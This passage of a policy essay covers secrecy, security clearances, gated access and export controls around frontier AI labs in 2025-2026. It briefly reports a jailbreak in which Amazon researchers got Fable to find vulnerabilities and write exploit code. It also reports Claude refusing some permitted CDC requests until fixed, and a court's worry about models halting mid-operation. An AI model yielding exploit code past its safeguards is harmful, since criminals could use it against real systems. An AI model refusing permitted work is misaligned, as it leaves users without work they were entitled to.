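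The government's more recent experience supports the worry about ethnic profiling. In 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative to combat economic espionage, but it also prosecuted academics for failing to disclose Chinese ties. Several of those cases failed, and the department ended the program in 2022, conceding that it had created a perception of bias. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, which Xie and colleagues published in 2023, 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. Even so, a lab that singled out its Chinese staff could expect a similar reaction, and some of them might leave and take its methods with them.

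### China restricts the researchers

Leading Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish the weights of many of their models, but the Chinese government restricts where some of the people who built them can travel.

Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, has reported that Chinese authorities have restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since early 2026. On September 28 it reported that the limits had widened to cover well-known startup founders and some of their families. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the report, the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need Beijing's permission for even a short trip abroad. Officials had become more worried about losing talent after Meta bought the Chinese startup Manus for $2 billion, a deal Beijing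 later forced it to undo.

A published rule now supplements these private instructions. Citing a state newspaper, *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports that officials may stop people from leaving China if they suspect them of breaching the rules on exports or technology deals and so putting the security of the country's industry or technology at risk. The rule took effect on September 15, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). RYT9's *จีนยกระดับกฎควบคุมเดินทาง* (2026) relays a Kyodo report that the rule also covers Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies, though it is unclear how officials will enforce it.

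It can make sense for a company to restrict its staff while giving away its model weights. Once the weights are public there is no file left to steal, but its researchers still know how to build the next model. American labs guard their weights closely and have much less control over their people. A lab can ask an engineer to sign a confidentiality agreement, but the engineer can resign and fly to another country the next day. Even an American with a Top Secret clearance can quit and emigrate, although the duty to keep the secrets continues.

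China's method has its own drawbacks. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious specialists may have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving. Those who leave may end up at American labs, and the September rule could make them harder for those labs to vet. A Chinese researcher who flies home from San Francisco to see a sick parent may now have to wonder whether officials will let them return, and what they might ask for in exchange.

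## Are the labs becoming cleared defense contractors?

To handle classified US government information, a frontier lab needs a facility clearance for the company as well as clearances for the employees involved. Anthropic has received a Top Secret facility clearance, and several of its rivals also supply models to military and intelligence users. To that extent, the labs have already entered the defense industry. How much this affects the secrecy of their own research depends on what a facility clearance covers.

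### How a company gets and keeps a clearance

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A federal agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, and the company must need classified information for a legitimate government purpose. These conditions are in eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, part of the National Industrial Security Program's rules (32 CFR Part 117). A lab therefore can't get a clearance simply to prove that its security is good. The process has five main steps:

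1. The sponsor sends a request to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), with a form that specifies what classified information the contract involves. If the company is still bidding, the sponsoring agency must confirm that it needs access before the award, as *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance* explains.
2. The company signs a security agreement with the Defense Department and fills in a certificate of its foreign interests, according to Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*. If it has parent companies, it also submits a chart of who owns what percentage, as described in DCSA's *Companies in Mitigation Process*.
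3. Key managers get personal clearances at the company's level or higher. They include the senior manager, the officer who runs the security program and the official responsible for insider threats. The government may let other executives stay uncleared if the company formally excludes them from classified information.
4. DCSA reviews foreign ownership, control or influence. It looks for foreign interests that could gain access to secrets or disrupt classified work. A company can often reduce the risk, for example by putting American directors between a foreign owner and the classified work.
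5. DCSA grants the clearance at a particular level. It decides separately whether the company can store classified material on its own premises.

Getting a facility clearance can take a long time. Anthropic's vetting took 18 months. According to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, DCSA handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year, returns 67% of them as incomplete and does not publish a processing time.

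A cleared company must inspect its own security every year and admit DCSA's inspectors. It must report changes in its ownership, key managers or foreign ties, as well as suspicious contacts and any loss of classified material. If the company fails to meet its security obligations, DCSA can suspend its eligibility for new classified contracts or revoke the clearance. DCSA can also end the clearance when the company no longer has classified work.

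### The labs' classified work

In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, allowing it to spend up to $200 million on each.

AI labs' models have often reached classified networks through other companies. In 2024 Microsoft put GPT-4 on an isolated network for US intelligence agencies. Defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude through the software contractor Palantir since November 2024, according to *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. From March 2025 the Defense Department also used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, on partners' platforms.

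OpenAI also delivered model weights to Los Alamos National Laboratory in 2025, after announcing that January that it would run one of its reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. In 2026 OpenAI and Google agreed to supply models for the military's classified networks. OpenAI published excerpts from its agreement, but neither company has released the full text, so outsiders cannot check how any limits on use fit with the rest of the contract.

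It is harder to establish which labs hold their own clearances, partly because companies are not allowed to use a clearance for advertising. Anthropic's clearance became public through its lawsuit against the government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that Anthropic held its own clearance while supplying Claude through partners.

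The evidence for the other labs is indirect. Google's government business runs a cloud service authorized for Top Secret data, and xAI's parent, SpaceX, launches secret satellites. OpenAI has said its own cleared engineers would support the military's classified use of its models. This suggests that these labs or their affiliates hold facility clearances, but it doesn't show which legal entities hold them. DCSA assesses parents and subsidiaries separately, so SpaceX's clearance would not automatically extend to xAI.

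### What a clearance covers

The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) protects classified information that contractors receive or develop. A cleared company keeps control of its own trade secrets, so Anthropic's commercial models, training methods and safety research did not become classified when the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) approved the company.

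The coverage is narrow, as the example of OpenAI's model weights at Los Alamos shows. Once a copy of a model is on a classified computer, Los Alamos has to control what leaves that machine, including its scientists' questions and the model's answers. But OpenAI still has the original weights on its own servers and can sell access to them, change them or publish them without a declassification official's permission.

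A lab may know less than its customer about how the customer uses the model. Anthropic could not see the Defense Department's prompts to Claude or access the risk scores that Claude Gov recorded for them.

The separation would be harder to maintain if engineers trained a copy of a model on classified documents. Models can repeat passages from their training data, so the government would probably treat the new weights as classified. The lab would then have a classified model and a commercial one with mostly the same design.

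Classified work could also make the rest of a company more secretive, since one set of security rules is easier to run than two. Anthropic has shown little sign of this so far, as it has published information about its internal controls and its loss curve.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's clearance did not stop it from publishing its research, but its military business raised the question of whether a supplier can restrict how the government uses its product. By January 2026 its terms for the Defense Department allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

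In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree or be designated a supply-chain risk, a status meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage government systems. He also raised the possibility of declaring Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and forcing it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

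Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with it. In March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and the company challenged the designations in two courts.

| Government action | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Designation under a 2010 defense procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal district court, San Francisco | Struck down on August 27, 2026 |
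| Ban across federal agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors | Federal district court, San Francisco | Blocked |
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington | Upheld 2–1 on September 25, 2026; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

The courts applied different laws, but they also weighed similar facts differently. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The government had dropped its earlier claim that Anthropic could, and argued instead that the company might deliver a sabotaged update. Lin noted that the department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. The day after the designation, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had also told Anthropic by email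 that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The D.C. Circuit majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes its concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

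Claude could refuse a request without anyone at Anthropic intervening. In 2025 the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But the military used a different version, which it could test for refusals in advance. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

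The litigation is over whether the government can treat a refusal to change contract terms as a security threat and exclude Anthropic from other contractors' military work. Nobody disputes that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, which Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) calls a "fundamental prerogative" that the company has never challenged.

The D.C. Circuit had not ruled on the rehearing request by mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

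For now, a lab can keep its own terms if it is willing to lose the military as a customer. Michael said in September that about 90% of the military's classified AI work had moved to other suppliers, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Analysts using Palantir's Maven system, which had included Claude, now had ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. In October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. But the Pentagon had missed its end-of-August deadline for the switch because Claude was built into so many systems, according to the Korean news site iNews24, which cited the BBC.

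Anthropic estimated that the full set of government measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the value of its $200 million agreement. Yet in April, while the dispute was in court, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's Mythos model, according to news reports that Lin cited.

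OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break and said the deal included safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told employees these were "safety theater". Amodei runs a competitor, and judging his claim would require seeing the unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract.

The dispute could also discourage labs from speaking publicly, even about unclassified matters. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech, but the D.C. Circuit majority rejected the retaliation claim. Anthropic argues that the majority's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the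 decision stands, a lab with military customers will have a commercial reason to keep its disagreements with them private.

### Could a traditional contractor have the labs' business?

The labs get much of their money from consumers and private companies, take foreign investment, employ many foreign researchers and sell to customers around the world. A traditional weapons maker could also, within limits, get money from private customers and take foreign investment, but it would need the government's permission to let foreign staff work on its main products or to sell those products abroad.

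Cleared companies are allowed to sell to the public, as Boeing does with airliners and Microsoft does with office software. But weapons makers usually depend on government revenue, and the labs do not. Lockheed Martin earned 73% of its 2024 sales from the US government and 1% from American commercial customers. Anthropic's two-year agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, less than 1% of the $14 billion in annualized revenue that the company reported in February 2026. A lab can therefore refuse a military contract that Lockheed might need to survive.

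The public may get a more useful product than the military does. An official told Vincent that work that takes 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription would take four hours on government systems, because the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform did not let staff build agents or connect the model to their email.

Cleared contractors must disclose foreign investment and sometimes make special arrangements for it. The foreign-interests certificate has long covered any foreign stake of 5% or more. The Japanese company SoftBank held about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025. Anthropic's brief lists Google and Amazon as the only publicly held companies with 10% or more of its stock, which does not rule out smaller foreign stakes or large holdings by private funds. Singapore's and Qatar's sovereign wealth funds both invested in Anthropic in 2025.

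Foreign stakes do not automatically disqualify a company from classified work. BAE Systems' American subsidiary does such work for the Pentagon under a special security agreement that limits its British parent's access and influence. A lab with only minority foreign investors might need much lighter restrictions, provided those investors have no power over its classified work.

The difference is greater for foreign staff. A cleared company may employ them on unclassified projects, but under the deemed-export rules a missile maker generally needs a license to show even unclassified designs to an engineer on a temporary visa. At a lab, the same engineer may help train the commercial model that a partner later installs on a classified network. The facility clearance rules require clearances for the company's key managers, but not for everyone who built the product.

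Lockheed earned 26% of its 2024 sales abroad, so foreign business is normal for a defense contractor. On the certificate, a company must report whether it gets 5% of its revenue from a single foreign customer or 30% from foreign customers overall, and a lab with most of its users overseas might well exceed the second threshold. But Lockheed's foreign buyers are mainly governments, and the US government must approve each weapons sale, whereas a student in Jakarta can subscribe to Claude with a credit card.

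## Who decides which outsiders may use the strongest models?

However, not every version of Claude is available to everyone who can pay. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that only organizations it chose could use. OpenAI vets customers who want its models' help with riskier security work. Since June the US government has also helped decide who gets the strongest models, using a test whose contents are secret.

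### Project Glasswing

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. That skill could help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, so Anthropic wanted defenders to have the model first.

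Anthropic's announcement named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentioned more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and to test their defenses with simulated attacks. The company offered up to $100 million in free usage and expected partners to share what they learned when they could.

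On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains the choice by the damage an attack would do, estimating that for most of the partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet security requirements, which the announcement did not list. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency got access too. Anthropic consulted US officials about the expansion but presented the choice of partners as its own.

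In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into its Cyber Verification Program, which takes applications and has three levels of access. According to Anthropic's help page, organizations with an enterprise or developer account can apply for any level, while customers on individual and team plans are eligible for one, Defense Access.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Mythos 5.2, which is restricted, and Claude Fable 5.2, which is publicly available, are "the same underlying model". Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Since August, enterprise customers have also been able to use a Mythos model to scan their code and suggest patches, but they can't give it instructions directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer, because a customer who receives only a patch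 can't steer the model toward writing an attack.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's program, Trusted Access for Cyber, is open to individuals as well as organizations. In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused a user's request for a working attack on a published software flaw. For an approved user, the same model wrote the attack and a vulnerable test server to try it on, but it would not run the attack against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared to run it against a live website as well. OpenAI trained this version mainly to refuse less, and said it was not meant to be much more capable than the ordinary one.

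The program is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. An individual applying for Blue must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, protect the account with a physical security key, live in a supported region and pass an identity check. Organizations may have to describe their security work and how they plan to use the model. Red is for businesses, which need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialized model. OpenAI says approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not resell their access.

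An applicant who fails the identity check has less recourse than most people who are refused a security clearance. OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule the result or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has admitted to a technical error in its verification process. It removed access from the affected Blue users and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

### Executive Order 14409

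President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a test of models' hacking abilities and a framework for early access. The process has four parts:

1. Officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), among others, develop a "classified benchmarking process". They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
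2. The director of the NSA decides which models pass the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
3. A developer that joins the framework can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
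4. The developer and the government together select those trusted partners, the outside organizations that get the model early.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though many summaries describe them as a period before public release. If a lab planned to give a model to partners on October 1 and to the public on November 1, the government could have it from early September.

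The 30-day period is a compromise. Trump had refused to sign an earlier version of the order with a 90-day period, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the shorter period would let labs take part without delaying their releases.

Section 3 also says that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Just Security, a legal publication, argues that the president could not have imposed such a system without a statute anyway. But the clause limits only what officials can do under section 3. Ten days later, the government used export rules to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models.

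Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, objected that only part of the process is voluntary. "You can decline the program," he wrote. "You can't decline the label." He is right about models already on sale, because the NSA can open an account and test them. His objection is less convincing for an unreleased model, which the agency can hardly test unless the developer provides it.

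### How voluntary was it?

Before the framework existed, OpenAI had to decide whether to cooperate. On June 26 it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organizations (RANE, 2026). OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models came out on July 9.

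Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the government had created an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approvals, PYMNTS reported. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the later framework "voluntary" in name only.

The word "licensing" overstates the government's legal power. Operating without a required license is illegal, but the order contains no penalty for declining to take part. Still, OpenAI had reason to expect trouble if it refused, because the government had just forced a competitor's models off the market. A lab's freedom to refuse depends on the government's other powers over it, which the order doesn't limit.

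### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, a White House official told Semafor. On August 4 they reviewed it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Before the meeting, the White House would not comment on whether it would publish the framework. It then said it did not plan to release the details, Semafor reported. Forlini also reported in Fortune that only a select group of companies would know the details, but could not establish whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid outside input or something else.

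The order makes the test classified but not the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out. The government still chose to keep the framework private, as a company might. A White House official told Axios that when information is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Some of the framework's contents have leaked. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes reports that it covers closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer keeps, if they are state-of-the-art and present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said it did not clearly define either condition. Developers should reportedly submit models that are nearly ready to launch. During the review, the models stay in a high-security environment that logs access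 in detail and limits which employees can use them. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the lab's own, but it could also mean government employees, since the order calls for insider-risk protections when a lab shares a model with the government.

Smaller and open-source developers have two complaints. The first is that a few dominant companies helped shape the rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios, while companies not invited to the August meeting could not read the final version. Semafor noted that these companies might have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms.

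The other complaint is that the framework appears to leave out open-weight models. Their developers would have fewer obstacles to a release, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Companies that work with open weights also don't know whether they could submit a model. The omission weakens the framework as a security measure too, because Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot release open-weight models that are close to the American frontier, and anyone can download them without being a trusted partner.

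Critics in Washington objected to the secrecy itself. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and said the country could not regulate AI with "secret, voluntary rules". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, wrote that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bill for civilian oversight of frontier AI, argued that the job "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already did some of this work. In June, officials told it to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes.

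The criticism did not change the policy that summer. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. Bessent's department is one of the three that the order put in charge of the test and the framework. Trump said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). That is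 a much wider group than the August meeting included. But the framework was still unpublished on October 13, and people can't say much about a framework they haven't read. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still did not know that day, including whether the framework prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework is unclassified, so the White House could publish it without declassifying anything.

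### The case for a secret threshold

A public threshold would show rivals and criminals which abilities the NSA considers dangerous, and developers could game it. Suppose a model became "covered" if it could break into seven of ten test networks without help. A lab that wanted to avoid the label could train its model to stop at six. A hostile government could build copies of the ten networks and train its own model until it broke into all of them.

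The example supports keeping the ten networks secret. The NSA also spies on foreign computer systems, so a realistic test might reveal which software it attacks or which American systems it worries about. Reed Albergotti wrote in Semafor that a head start on new models could help the government with offensive hacking, "something you'd want to keep private anyway".

This argument is weaker as a reason to hide the general standard. Anthropic had already said publicly that Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws and chain them together to take over a computer, so it is no secret that these abilities matter. The government could say, for instance, that the standard covers models able to break into well-defended software without human help, and keep the tasks and scores classified.

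Secrecy may not do much to prevent gaming either, because the labs with the most reason to game the test are the ones most likely to learn about it. The order allows officials to share assessments with them. Even if officials shared nothing, a lab could compare the NSA's decisions with its own test scores. If one model scored 60 on the lab's internal test and was not designated, and the next scored 70 and was designated, the threshold is probably between those scores. A few more models would narrow the range. A university researcher with no models to submit could not learn about the threshold this way.

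### The case against it

If outsiders can't see the test, they can't judge whether its threshold is so low that it would delay harmless models or so high that it would let dangerous ones through. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and that the public can't comment on the criteria, though it usually can when the federal government sets standards.

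Albergotti acknowledged that the government does not use secret methods to approve drugs or test cars, but he thought the same standard was too much to expect of AI reviews. Nobody can yet certify that an AI model is safe, so he saw the reviews' real purpose as warning the government about what is coming. If he is right, the public loses less by not seeing the test, and customers should not treat a reviewed model as an approved one, though it is hard to tell them this while the framework is secret.

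The criteria for government access to models can be public. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, contrasts the order with the EU's AI Act, whose published articles give European officials power to request documents and evaluate models. Companies and voters can read and debate those powers, even if they never see a particular evaluation.

It is possible in principle to check a classified test. Members of Congress's intelligence committees can question the NSA about its secret programs, and the order lets officials share assessments with researchers. But the order doesn't require anyone outside the executive branch to review the test. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model, and warned that narrow criteria could leave gaps.

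The objection is much stronger when applied to the trusted partners. Suppose two banks run similar software and only one gets a new model a month early. That bank can find and fix flaws in its software while the other waits, and can tell customers it is better protected. Publishing a rule for who qualifies would reveal nothing about the test. Publishing the names might attract hackers who want to steal access, but Anthropic named its 11 launch partners anyway.

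The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organizations that CISA should help get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Without a list or a rule, outsiders can't check whether such organizations get early access or whether it goes mostly to large companies with good connections in Washington. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner, two months after Anthropic had reportedly given NATO access on its own.

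### What is classified

The government has classified its own test, but the model and the research behind it remain the lab's.

| Item | Status | Who can release it |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA's test | Classified | An official with authority to declassify it |
| The threshold | Classified, according to Axios | An official with authority to declassify it |
| The NSA's assessment of a model | Shared "as appropriate"; may reveal classified details of the test | The government, at least for any classified part |
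| The framework | Unclassified but unpublished | The White House |
| The choice of trusted partners | Unpublished under the framework | The government and the lab, subject to any agreement between them |
| The model, its weights and the lab's own test results | The lab's own information | The lab |

The third row could limit what a lab may say about its own model. If officials gave the lab a classified assessment, only cleared employees could read it, and they could not share it with uncleared colleagues who built the model. The lab could still run its own hacking tests and publish the scores, as Anthropic does for its Mythos models. Its chief executive might therefore be able to discuss the model's hacking abilities publicly but not disclose that the NSA had reached the same conclusion.

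### Vetting customers

The labs' access programs differ from trade secrecy. A company normally keeps its trade secrets from competitors, yet Google, which sells rival models, was a launch partner in Glasswing. Anthropic could admit Google because customers send requests to Mythos without receiving the weights or learning how Anthropic trained the model.

The programs also differ from a security clearance, since Anthropic wants its partners to tell others about the flaws they find once those flaws are fixed. Approval lets partners do things that ordinary customers can't, and by default Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to check for misuse. This is closer to the rules for dangerous drugs, which pharmacists may handle and most customers may not, though anyone can read about their effects.

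The labs also don't investigate customers the way the government investigates its own staff. OpenAI wants to know who applicants are and what systems they work on, but its published requirements don't mention debts or foreign relatives. That may be enough for its purpose, since the company can watch how people use the model and cut them off, whereas a government can't make someone forget a document.

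The executive order involves an official in choosing which outsiders get access, so the process looks more like government control. In April Anthropic's chief executive could have added a partner to Glasswing without anyone's approval. The order leaves that legal right intact, but after June a lab might hesitate to use it. Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for "a set of US organizations" only after the government had approved.

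## What did the June 2026 export order do?

Anthropic needed that approval because two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had put export controls on Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Claude Fable 5. For 18 days Anthropic could not lawfully give foreigners access to Fable without a government license, and for the first two weeks it offered neither model to any customer.

### From release to withdrawal

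Anthropic released both models, Fable and Mythos, on June 9, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing, then found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

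At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg saw a copy and reported on it in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), published by News Times. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary. A customer later said in a lawsuit that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone on the night of June 12 and left its older ones running.

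Lutnick partly lifted the controls on June 26. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to the organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The controls on Fable stayed in place, so the public still had neither model.

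On June 30, Lutnick announced in a post that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable was available again the next day.

The U.S. has lifted all the license requirements in the June 12 letter. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases models, and disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company breaks these commitments or circumstances change, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). On June 30, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government before giving Mythos to the rest of its Glasswing partners. The export order no longer required this, so the government kept some informal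 influence over who got the model.

### Export law and foreign employees

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian technology that could have military uses, usually through public regulations. It can act faster by sending an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a license for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before a broader public rule.

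The order applied to Anthropic's own staff through the rule on deemed exports. Under this rule, quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a chip designer in Texas shows a controlled blueprint to an Indian colleague on a work visa, the law treats the designer as having sent the blueprint to India. By the same logic, an Anthropic engineer on a visa who opened Mythos in San Francisco would have received an export.

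Anthropic described the order as covering "any foreign national", but Lutnick used the legal term "foreign person", which excludes green card holders. A Chinese citizen with a green card could therefore have kept working on the models, while a Canadian on a work visa could not. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government might be locking out some of the researchers it needed to fix the problem. The June 26 letter readmitted Anthropic's foreign employees to Mythos but did not change the restrictions on Fable, the model whose safeguards needed repair.

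Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time. The order applied even to foreigners inside the United States, and an internet address shows a user's rough location but not their nationality. Business customers were no easier to check. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Legion, an American company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, has Canadian developers working from Canada. To keep serving Legion, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of Legion's staff.

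Reddie remarks that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, which is possible, since it made the order's effects hard to ignore. But Anthropic had 90 minutes to act and faced the threat of prosecution, so it had little chance of building anything more selective.

### The legal basis

Because the government did not publish the letter, lawyers first had to guess which powers Lutnick had used. Just Security pointed to the power to restrict exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, and it cites different provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

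- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second provision concerns particular countries, yet the order applied to every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking capabilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls the worldwide requirement "without precedent".

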